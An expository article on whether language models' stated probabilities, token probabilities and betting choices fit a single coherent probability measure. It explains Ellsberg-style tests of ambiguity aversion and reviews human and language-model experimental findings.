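# Do language models behave as if they hold coherent probabilities, or do they show ambiguity attitudes?

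## What it would mean for a language model to have probabilities

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When a user asks how likely a party is to win an election, or a patient to have kidney disease, the model replies with a number, and when the user offers two gambles on the same event, it picks one. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked out the conditions a person's answers and choices must meet for the person to count as assigning probabilities to events. A language model meets them if a single probability measure fits all its answers and choices about a given set of events.

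A probability measure is a rule that gives every event a number and obeys three axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates them with a die. Let Ω be the full list of outcomes, here the six faces, and let an event be any selection from that list, such as "even". Then:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A;
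- P(Ω) = 1;
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen.

Many tests of language models rely on two simple consequences of the probability axioms. Exactly one of an event and its complement must happen, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. And if B happens whenever A does, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B consists of A plus a remainder whose probability is at least zero.

Suppose a model answers four separate questions about one football match. It gives 50% to a home win, 30% to a draw, 35% to an away win, and 70% to "the home side does not lose". Each number looks plausible on its own, but no probability measure fits all four. The first three add up to 115%, although exactly one of those results must occur. The 70% should be 80% if we add the figures for a home win and a draw, or 65% if we subtract the figure for an away win from 100%. We can't tell from these answers which number is wrong,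 because incoherence is a property of the answers taken together.

Real models have given answers like these. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked models for the probability of uncertain claims and of their negations. One of the models was GPT-4o, a long-superseded OpenAI model from 2024. Its two probabilities added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59 of 100 pairs, even after they averaged five answers to each question.

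### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence means agreement with the axioms of probability, which is a weak requirement. Apart from assigning 1 to what is certain and 0 to what is impossible, the axioms leave the starting probabilities open. Suppose a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning, in a town where it rains one day in five. The forecasts are coherent because the two numbers sum to one, but they are useless because they are so far from the actual frequency of rain.

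First, the forecaster lacks calibration, which is a match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Only 20% of the days with a 90% forecast turn out wet. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bins, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. Here the error is 0.70.

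The forecaster also lacks accuracy, in the sense of numbers close to what actually happened. A common yardstick is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the result (1 for rain, 0 for none). The forecaster scores 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65, where zero is perfect and a permanent 50% would earn 0.25. A rival who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, yet cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. (Papers on language models also use "accuracy" for the plain share of questions that a model gets right.)

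Calibrated answers can still be incoherent. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain every day. The same forecaster, when asked whether it will stay dry, says 100% on every dry day and 0% on every wet one. Both series of answers are calibrated, but on a dry day they add up to 120%. A good calibration score therefore doesn't show that a language model's answers are coherent. Coherent answers, in turn, may be far from the truth.

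### Probabilities behind choices

Someone may act on a probability without ever stating it. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe a betting game that reveals such a probability. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain politician wins re-election, and Patrick then decides whether John must buy the ticket from him or sell it to him at that price. If John thinks the politician has a 25% chance of winning, his safe price is $25. At $10, he might have to sell the ticket for less than he thinks it is worth, and at $40, he might have to buy it for more. This reasoning assumes that the stakes are small enough for John to value each extra dollar equally, and that he doesn't mind whether he buys or sells.

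In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage found a way to do without a fixed value for money. He considered bets that pay x₁ if event E₁ happens, x₂ if E₂ happens, and so on, and showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms ranks such bets by

W = U(x₁)·μ(E₁) + … + U(xₙ)·μ(Eₙ),

where U measures how much the agent values each outcome and μ is a probability measure that the preferences pin down uniquely. Choosing the bet with the highest W is subjective expected utility. Two of the axioms matter most here, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain. By one of them, the event on which an agent would rather stake a prize must not depend on what the prize is. The other is the sure-thing principle: if two bets pay the same amount whenever some event occurs, changing that shared amount must not change which bet the agent prefers.

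Savage's standard thus ties together having probabilities and using them in one particular way, by averaging utilities. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, separated the two. They dropped the sure-thing principle and strengthened the axiom about staking prizes, and arrived at agents who rank bets by

W = V(x₁, μ(E₁); …; xₙ, μ(Eₙ)),

where V need not be an average of utilities. This weaker property is probabilistic sophistication. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, describe it as a procedure in two stages: the agent first uses its probabilities to turn a bet into a list of prizes with odds, and then ranks the lists. Only the odds count. If such an agent thinks rain 30% likely, a prize for rain is worth exactly as much to it as a lottery ticket with a known 30% chance of the same prize.

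The difference shows up in a famous set of gambles due to the economist Maurice Allais:

| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 2A | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 2B | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A. Under expected utility, the first choice implies 0.11·U($1m) > 0.10·U($5m) + 0.01·U($0), and the second implies the reverse, so no utilities can produce both. But someone can accept every figure in the table and still choose this way. A rule V that treats the drop from certainty to 99% as a bigger loss than the drop from 11% to 10% can rank the gambles this way, and an agent who follows it is probabilistically sophisticated.

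Daniel Ellsberg's examples from 1961 are harder to reconcile with coherent probabilities. In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies that it is less likely. No choice of V can resolve this conflict, because it arises at the first stage, where the agent assigns probabilities to events.

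The urn differs from an ordinary gamble because it involves ambiguity. Under risk, an agent knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Under ambiguity, the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Ellsberg tied ambiguity to the amount, type and reliability of a person's information and to how far its sources agree. Older writing often credits the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who contrasted "risk" with "uncertainty" in 1921. But Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Knight meant the absence of objective probabilities, and that he expected people to form an estimate anyway and act on it as they would on any other odds. Knight's agents would therefore have been probabilistically sophisticated. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones, in a pattern that no single probability measure can explain. It is a feature of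 an agent's choices, so two agents may face the same urn with the same gaps in their knowledge and only one of them may show it.

A language model should count as having probabilities if a single probability measure underlies all its choices, whether or not it maximizes expected utility. A model that makes Allais's choices violates expected utility but may still meet this standard.

### Four ways to read a probability off a model

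The most direct method is to ask. The stated probability is the number that the model writes in reply, such as "73%".

A second number comes from the model's internal computation. Before writing each token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can look up the numbers for the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to one. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the largest of the four as the model's confidence in its answer. A longer answer spans several tokens, so researchers combine their probabilities, for instance by taking the geometric mean.

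Sampling doesn't require access to a model's internals. Because the model's output is partly random, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Terranova and colleagues drew ten answers per question, so seven answers of "B" gave B a probability of 0.7. With ten draws, the estimate can take only eleven values.

Finally, a researcher can offer the model bets. In one set of prompts from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), a bet gains r points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise. An agent that maximises average points should take the bet when the event's probability exceeds 1/(r + 1), which is 33%, 20%, 10% and 5% for r = 2, 4, 9 and 19. If a model accepts at r = 4 and refuses at r = 2, its choices imply a probability between 20% and 33%, even if it would state a different number.

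These readings can disagree for reasons that have little to do with confusion about the event. A token probability for "B" is the chance that the model *writes* B, which may not be its probability that B is *true*. Softmax and rescaling make the token probabilities sum to one across the options, and sampled frequencies also sum to one by construction. Totals of one within a single prompt are therefore no evidence of coherence, which has to be tested by comparing answers across prompts.

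When the answer is a single token and the researcher samples from the model's unaltered distribution, answer frequencies and token probabilities must match apart from sampling noise. They can differ when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because each run follows its own line of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning for the same case and asked for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model had written. So "the model's probability" may refer to the trained network or to the network together with a particular preceding text, and the two can give different probabilities.

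The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured the token probability of each answer in different contexts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Kim and Kang held the models' stated probabilities fixed, but changing the context still reversed whether the token or stated probabilities looked better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

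A stated probability is a piece of text and can reflect habits of writing. Terranova and colleagues found that stated confidences were often multiples of five. Some were below 25% for the chosen answer to a four-option question, although the best guess should have a probability of at least 25%. Stated confidence can also be only loosely related to token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the probabilities of the answer's tokens accounted for only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence that the model stated in the same run. Bets also involve attitudes to risk. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often had a higher probability threshold for acting when the prompt described the action as a bet than when it described the same decision in other terms, and they note that risk aversion could explain this.

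None of the four is simply the right one. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by sampled frequencies and then stated numbers. In free-form answers that advantage disappeared, and verbal hedges ("probably", "I think") did better than token probabilities. But the best-calibrated reading is not necessarily the one that guides behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions and then let them decline to answer. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after controlling for token probability. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from the models' internal activity that both are partial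 readings of something richer.

The gaps also seem to narrow as models improve. Terranova and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Kim and Kang's largest model had 72 billion. Both studies used models well behind the frontier. In Smolin and Wilder's study, a single stated probability from the strongest models had over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers could extract from a model's other answers and decisions combined.

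### What "as if" claims

By Savage's theorem, if an agent's choices satisfy his axioms, there are a probability measure μ and a utility function U such that the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of U under μ. The theorem does not show that the agent actually calculates expected utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, makes this explicit for language models. He grades how closely a set of choices follows expected utility, from random picking to unfailing maximisation, and attributes no inner procedure to the chooser. He notes that because this grading assumes a probability measure, it cannot serve as a test for ambiguity aversion.

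Smolin and Wilder turned the "as if" idea into a prediction task. For each of 500 cases in three settings (kidney screening, a party game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments), they gave a model 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and some for a decision. They then inferred a single hidden number per case from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They concede that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

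A sharper test is whether the stated probability could itself be that hidden number. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, reason that a genuine belief should contain all the information about the event that the agent uses to act. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of a hundred patients but orders tests mainly for those who turn out to be ill. Its actions then use information that the 30% leaves out, so no roughly rational agent, whatever its goals, could believe that number and act that way.

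None of this shows whether the hidden number corresponds to a definite pattern of activity inside the network or to several mechanisms that happen to agree on the cases tested. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the network's internal activity. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model declined fewer questions when they strengthened an internal pattern associated with high confidence, and more when they suppressed it.

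"As if" claims are also much easier to refute than to establish. A finite set of choices that fits one probability measure generally fits many (the bets at r = 2 and r = 4 allowed any probability from 20% to 33%), and after one more choice, no measure may fit. But two strict preferences about one urn can be enough to rule out every measure. Because a language model's choices vary from run to run, a researcher must first show that the two preferences are stable and not an accident of sampling.

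## How an Ellsberg test detects ambiguity aversion

An Ellsberg test offers a subject bets on an urn and checks whether any single probability measure could lie behind the choices. With Ellsberg's three-colour urn (30 red balls, 60 black or yellow), the subject chooses between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
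| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

The typical choices are bets 1 and 4. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so a subject with a probability for each colour simply prefers the bet more likely to win. A strict preference for bet 1 over bet 2 means

P(red) > P(black).

A strict preference for bet 4 over bet 3 means

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

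and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. The derivation never uses the numbers 30 and 60, so it holds whatever the subject believes about the urn, provided that those beliefs stay the same from one choice to the next.

Choosing bets 2 and 3 produces the same contradiction in reverse, a pattern economists call ambiguity seeking. A subject who thinks red is more likely than black can coherently choose bets 1 and 3, as can one who thinks black is more likely and chooses bets 2 and 4.

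*Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (Whelan, 2025) shows that people who choose bets 1 and 4 aren't avoiding risk, in the sense of variance in the payoff, though they often feel that they are. Take a bet that pays 1 or 0. If the chance of winning is known to be 0.5, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose the chance is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The variance is 0.16 in each case, and the gap between the two cases adds 0.09, which makes 0.25 again. In general the variance is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average chance of winning, so the spread around μ doesn't affect it. Uncertainty about the odds does raise the variance of many other kinds of gamble, and Whelan suspects that some apparent ambiguity aversion comes from mistakenly thinking that it does so here too.

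Ellsberg's other design uses two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, some mix of red and black in an unknown proportion, and urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn II for either colour. If they prefer a bet on red from urn II to a bet on red from urn I, then P(red in urn I) < 1/2. The same preference for black implies that P(black in urn I) < 1/2. The two probabilities would then sum to less than one, but they must sum to one because every ball in urn I is red or black.

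### Why one choice of the known urn proves nothing

Suppose an experimenter asks only about red, and the subject picks urn II. The subject may think that urn I holds only 40 red balls. That belief is coherent, and a bet on black would reveal it, because the subject would switch to urn I. Or the subject may think that urn I is split evenly, which makes the two bets equally good, so the choice depends on habit or on which bet came first. The experimenter therefore has to offer a bet on black too and break the tie.

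An Ellsberg test can use one choice among three bets instead of two separate choices if a small difference in prize or odds breaks the tie between the bets. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) describes an urn with five red balls and ten that are black or white. A bet on red pays a prize, while a bet on black or on white pays the same prize plus a small bonus. If P(white) is at least 1/3, the white bet is better than the red one. If P(white) is less than 1/3, P(black) must be more than 1/3, so the black bet is better than the red one. A subject with a single probability measure should therefore never pick red. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) varies the odds instead. The known urn has 49 white and 51 red balls, and the subject may bet on white, or on green or yellow from an unknown urn. Picking white implies that green and yellow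 each have a probability of at most 49%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Both tests require the subject to accept what it is told about the urns' contents.

A subject may also avoid the unknown urn because somebody else knows what is in it. It is often wise not to bet against someone better informed, and Chen argues that people carry this habit into the laboratory. Chen therefore had participants fill one another's urns by sending symbols. The experiment had 418 participants, and the ambiguous bets were more popular than a fair coin in 14 of 16 sessions. Participants favoured them again in a second experiment with a €4 prize. But participants tended to bet on the symbol they had sent. If they expected others to think alike, they may have believed that their odds were better than even, so their choices are consistent with an ordinary probability. Chen also describes an earlier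 experiment by Oechssler and Roomets, who filled the urn by letting balls bounce down a board of nails. Most subjects were still ambiguity averse, even though nobody had chosen the urn's contents.

The method of payment can hide ambiguity aversion as well. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa imagined a coin flip between bets 1 and 4 of the three-colour urn, and another between bets 2 and 3. Whatever the colour of the ball, exactly one bet in each pair wins, so both flips give a 50% chance of $100. The second flip combines two ambiguous bets, but their ambiguity cancels. An experimenter who asks for several choices and pays for one at random provides this kind of hedge. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) cites an Ellsberg experiment in which random payment roughly halved the measured aversion.

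### Models that allow Ellsberg's choices

In the summary of *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and said that a simple decision rule could describe it. Economists have since proposed many such rules. For the three below, let U($100) = 1 and U($0) = 0.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published maxmin expected utility in 1989. An agent who knows too little to settle on one probability measure keeps a whole set C of them, and judges each bet f by its worst case:

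W(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[U(f)],

where E_P is the average under P. For the urn, fix P(red) at 1/3 and let P(black) be anything from 0 to 2/3. Bet 1 is worth 1/3 under every measure, and bet 4 is worth 2/3. The worst case for bet 2 is an urn without black balls, so its value is 0. The worst case for bet 3 is an urn without yellow balls, so its value is 1/3. The agent chooses bets 1 and 4, having judged the two ambiguous bets by different urns. Less pessimism would do: Machina and Siniscalchi note that any set works if P(red) stays at 1/3 and P(black) ranges from below 1/3 to above it.

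Schmeidler's other model, Choquet expected utility, replaces the set of measures with a single capacity ν. A capacity gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and it never gives an event less than it gives to part of that event. But it need not be additive. An agent might have

- ν(red) = 1/3 and ν(black or yellow) = 2/3;
- ν(black) = ν(yellow) = 1/6;
- ν(red or black) = ν(red or yellow) = 1/2.

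Black and yellow get 1/6 each but 2/3 together, so the agent holds back 1/3 that it cannot divide between them. Multiplying each payoff by its capacity and adding up would give absurd results. If each of three colours had a capacity of 1/2, a bet worth 7, 8 or 9 depending on the colour would score 12, more than a sure 10. Schmeidler instead ranks the outcomes from best (x₁) to worst (xₙ) and weights each by the capacity that it adds:

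W = U(x₁)·ν(E₁) + U(x₂)·[ν(E₁ or E₂) − ν(E₁)] + …

These weights always sum to one. A bet with a single prize is then worth the capacity of the winning event, so the four bets score 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3.

The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, has two layers of probability. The agent gives each candidate measure P a weight M(P), works out the expected utility of the bet under each, and passes the results through a function φ before averaging:

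W(f) = the sum, over all P, of M(P)·φ(E_P[U(f)]).

If φ flattens out as it rises, the agent dislikes bets whose chance of winning depends on the unknown composition. Take φ(z) = √z, and suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that none or all of the 60 balls are black. Bet 1 scores √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, and bet 2 only ½√0 + ½√(2/3) ≈ 0.41. Bet 3 scores ½√1 + ½√(1/3) ≈ 0.79, and bet 4 scores √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. Squaring these scores turns them back into known chances of winning, which makes the models comparable:

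| Bet | Maxmin | Choquet | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If φ is a straight line, the two layers reduce to one, so the agent's probability of black is 1/3 and its ambiguity aversion disappears. On this account, ambiguity aversion is closely related to failing to multiply the probabilities in a two-stage lottery. Yoram Halevy found some evidence for this link in a 2007 experiment, where subjects who treated a two-stage lottery like the equivalent one-stage lottery were typically ambiguity neutral. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that a later experiment found a much weaker association.

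We can't infer from Ellsberg's choices which model is right, or even what the parameters of one model are. A maxmin agent with P(black) between 1/6 and 1/2 would produce exactly the Choquet scores in the table. So would an agent who considers the full range from 0 to 2/3 but puts a weight of 3/4 on the worst case and 1/4 on the best. Dembo and colleagues show that choices about such an urn can't distinguish caution about a narrow range from mild pessimism about a wide one.

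### Two indices from six matching probabilities

With an urn, the experimenter can make the colours symmetric. Elections, share prices and diseases lack this symmetry, so a subject who avoids a bet on one of them may just think the event unlikely. Researchers can use matching probabilities to measure ambiguity attitudes without knowing what the subject believes.

The matching probability m(E) is the known chance at which the subject is indifferent between a bet that wins a prize with that chance and a bet that wins the same prize if E happens. The experimenter offers both bets, raises or lowers the known chance depending on the answer, and repeats until m(E) is confined to a narrow range. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann needed three or four choices per event in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (2025). Because both bets offer the same prize, the subject's taste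 for money and risk does not affect m(E).

Now take a partition into three events, E₁, E₂ and E₃, and measure the matching probability of each event and of each complement ("not E₁" is the union of E₂ and E₃, and so on). Let S be the sum for the three single events and T the sum for the three unions. A subject with ordinary probabilities has S = 1 and T = 2, because each event belongs to two of the unions. The two indices measure departures from these values:

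ambiguity aversion = ½·(1 − S/3 − T/3)

insensitivity = 1 − (T − S)

*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural)* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the aversion and insensitivity indices. This section uses the scaling of von Gaudecker and colleagues. The aversion index is positive if the subject undervalues ambiguous bets on average and negative if the subject is ambiguity seeking. The insensitivity index measures how little the matching probabilities change as events become more likely. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) describes insensitivity as a tendency to treat likelihoods as fifty-fifty.

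To see why the subject's beliefs drop out, suppose that m(E) = 0.1 + 0.6·P(E) for every event that is neither impossible nor certain. Two subjects who share this attitude, but hold quite different beliefs, give these answers:

| P(E₁), P(E₂), P(E₃) | m of the single events | S | m of the complements | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.40, 0.52, 0.58 | 1.50 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.22 | 1.50 |

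Both have an aversion index of ½(1 − 0.30 − 0.50) = 0.10 and an insensitivity of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The individual answers differ, but the beliefs sum to one across the single events and to two across the unions, so S and T depend only on the attitude. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) use the title term for sets of events chosen so that unknown beliefs cancel out, and show that the resulting indices are valid under all the popular ambiguity theories.

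The two indices detect different failures. A subject with m(E) = 0.2 + 0.6·P(E) has no aversion on average and would value a bet on either colour of an evenly split two-colour urn at 0.5, so the two-urn test would not detect a problem. But the same subject would value a 10% event at 0.26 and a 90% event at 0.74. Ellsberg anticipated something similar in an example with ten colours, where he expected many people to prefer an unknown chance of winning to a known 10% chance.

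Both indices can be zero even when the answers are incoherent, because errors can cancel in the sums. For example, if someone gives the single events 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their complements 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, then S = 1 and T = 2, so both indices are zero, but E₁ and its complement add up to 1.1. A full test therefore also has to check the six answers separately.

Von Gaudecker and colleagues applied the method to 2,177 Dutch adults over six survey waves, using bets on the Amsterdam stock index. The average matching probabilities were 0.36 for a rise of more than 10% in six months, 0.36 for a fall of more than 5%, and 0.56 for anything in between. For the complements of these events, they were 0.52, 0.56 and 0.42, respectively. The first three sum to S = 1.28 and the complements to T = 1.50, which gives an aversion index of about 0.04 and an insensitivity index of 0.78. The average person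 in this sample disliked ambiguity only slightly but reacted far too little to differences in likelihood.

Some of this was error. In 14% of the comparisons where one event contained another, respondents valued the smaller event more highly, which no theory of ambiguity allows. In any one wave, 55% of respondents did this at least once. When von Gaudecker and colleagues modelled the errors separately, average insensitivity was 0.58. They sorted respondents into four groups of 20% to 30% each: close to neutral, ambiguity averse, ambiguity seeking, and too erratic to classify.

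### How people choose

Kuzmics and colleagues cite a survey of 39 Ellsberg-type experiments in which, on average, slightly more than half of subjects counted as ambiguity averse. Machina and Siniscalchi list similar findings beyond student samples, among business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. In a 1979 experiment, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the known share of red balls from 20% to 50% and found the most violations at 33%, where the known and unknown bets are closest in value. Ambiguity aversion shrinks substantially, but doesn't disappear, when subjects price each bet separately instead of choosing between two.

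People's ambiguity attitudes also depend on how likely the outcome is and whether it is a gain or a loss. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used bets on stock indices and found ambiguity aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses, but ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses. In the experiment that introduced the two indices, time pressure made people less sensitive to likelihood but not more averse to ambiguity. A single figure for human ambiguity aversion would therefore be a poor benchmark for a language model, unless the model is tested on comparable bets.

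Two experiments raise doubts about whether the models discussed earlier explain Ellsberg's choices. Kuzmics and colleagues used the 49/51 urn described above, but showed subjects two balls drawn with replacement from the unknown urn before the bet took effect. Each subject decided in advance how to bet after green-green, green-yellow, yellow-green and yellow-yellow. The most common plan, which 13 of 27 subjects chose, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white from the known urn after a mixed pair.

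That plan is worse than another one, whatever the urn contains. Suppose the subject bets on green after green-yellow and on yellow after yellow-green. The two orders are equally likely, so if the urn's share of green is g, the chance of winning after a mixed pair is ½g + ½(1 − g) = 50%. A bet on white wins only 49% of the time. The order of the balls acts as Raiffa's coin and removes the ambiguity. Maxmin, Choquet and smooth agents would all take the better plan, because they never choose a bet if another does better in every state. Yet 18 of the 27 subjects (67%) chose plans that were worse than another plan in every state.

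The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 83%, and the hedge is easy to miss. Kuzmics and colleagues reply that their subjects seem to have seen the task much as they would have seen Ellsberg's, since 15 of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed pairs said they would also have bet on white without seeing any balls. If the same motive produces both choices, that motive can't be ambiguity aversion as these models define it.

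Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, ran a larger test with 708 Americans. Someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back and draws again, and the subject wins $3 if the colours match. With a share p of red balls, the chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% for an even split and more for any other. A 60/40 urn, for instance, gives 52%. So the unknown urn is at least as good as the known 50/50 urn, whatever its mix. Still, 45% of subjects valued the known urn more, and the average valuations were $1.10 for the known urn and $1.01 for the unknown one.

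One treatment tested whether subjects understood the bet. Of 179 subjects, 147 correctly valued urns at least as highly when the mix was more lopsided, and practice with such urns didn't weaken subjects' preference for known odds. But Jabarian and Lazarus could not rule out another mistake. Subjects valued two draws from one unknown urn about the same as one draw from each of two separate unknown urns, as if the urn's mix could change between draws. A maxmin agent who believed this would worry about drawing a red ball from a mostly red urn and then a blue ball from a mostly blue one, and would be right to prefer the known urn. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people avoid ambiguity even where it can't hurt them, but weaker evidence against models of ambiguity aversion such as maxmin.

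Both experiments count how many people make each choice, and a majority can make Ellsberg's choices even if many people don't. Dembo and colleagues reanalysed data from 154 subjects, one subject at a time. Each subject had divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at changing prices. One asset paid off with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two with unknown probabilities that summed to 2/3. Dembo and colleagues scored each subject against each theory on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 means that the subject's departures from the theory wasted at most 10% of the budget.

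No subject's choices fitted a single probability measure perfectly, and only 20 subjects' choices fitted any consistent ranking of options. At a threshold score of 0.9, 29% of subjects passed as expected utility maximisers and 45% as probabilistically sophisticated. About 40% passed under a model that covers both maxmin and Choquet preferences, and 68% passed the loosest test, which allows the odds of the two unknown assets to change from choice to choice. The maxmin and Choquet model scored higher than a single probability measure for 43% of subjects and lower for 45%.

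Dembo and colleagues also had data from 168 people who faced the same task with all three probabilities known. These people's choices were no closer to expected utility than those of the subjects facing ambiguity. Much of what looks like a reaction to unknown odds may therefore be the ordinary inconsistency people show even when they know the odds.

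## What language models choose in Ellsberg tests

In two studies from 2026, several language models chose the urn with a known mix of colours every time or almost every time. In a typical Ellsberg experiment, about 59% of people are ambiguity averse, according to a review cited in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017). The models' choices may not reflect strong ambiguity aversion, because both studies offered the same prize on an evenly split urn and on an unknown one. If a model assigns the colours equal probability, the two bets are equally good, so a very slight preference, or a habit of picking the first option, could lead it to choose the same urn every time.

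### Both colours, in a fixed order

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put Ellsberg's two-urn question to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models came out between 2022 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Urn C held 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn U held 100 balls in an unknown mix. The model chose an urn for a $20 bet on red, then one for a $20 bet on black. Each response also included a confidence level, a short explanation, and a description of the reasoning as more intuitive or more analytical. Each model received the prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.5 (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

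The study's four benchmark models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. All four chose urn C for both colours in all 100 runs. Bini and colleagues also tested five other well-known departures from expected utility. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model made the choices typical of people:

| Typical human choices | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
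|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the known urn for both colours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Avoid a gamble described as a gain, but take the same gamble described as a loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuse a coin flip to win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Take a 0.1% chance of $5,000 over $5, but pay $5 to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 item, but not on a $125 item | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
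| Take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but wait the extra day if both are a month away | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Ellsberg's question was the only one of the six on which all four models gave the human answer every time.

The test included a bet on black, so a belief that urn U holds few red balls can't explain the result. But the prompt listed urn C first in both questions and did not allow indifference as an answer. A model that assigned equal probabilities to the colours, and picked the first option when two were equally good, would also have chosen urn C 200 times out of 200.

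The two answers were not independent either, because both questions came in one prompt. When the model chose an urn for black, it had already written its choice for red and a reason for it. The required format also put each choice before its explanation, so these models could not work out the odds in writing first.

If a model chose differently 3% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no exceptions in 100 runs. A hundred identical choices therefore put an upper bound of about 3% on the exception rate, but only for the prompt tested. They are little evidence about other wordings, and the choices might change if the urns swapped places.

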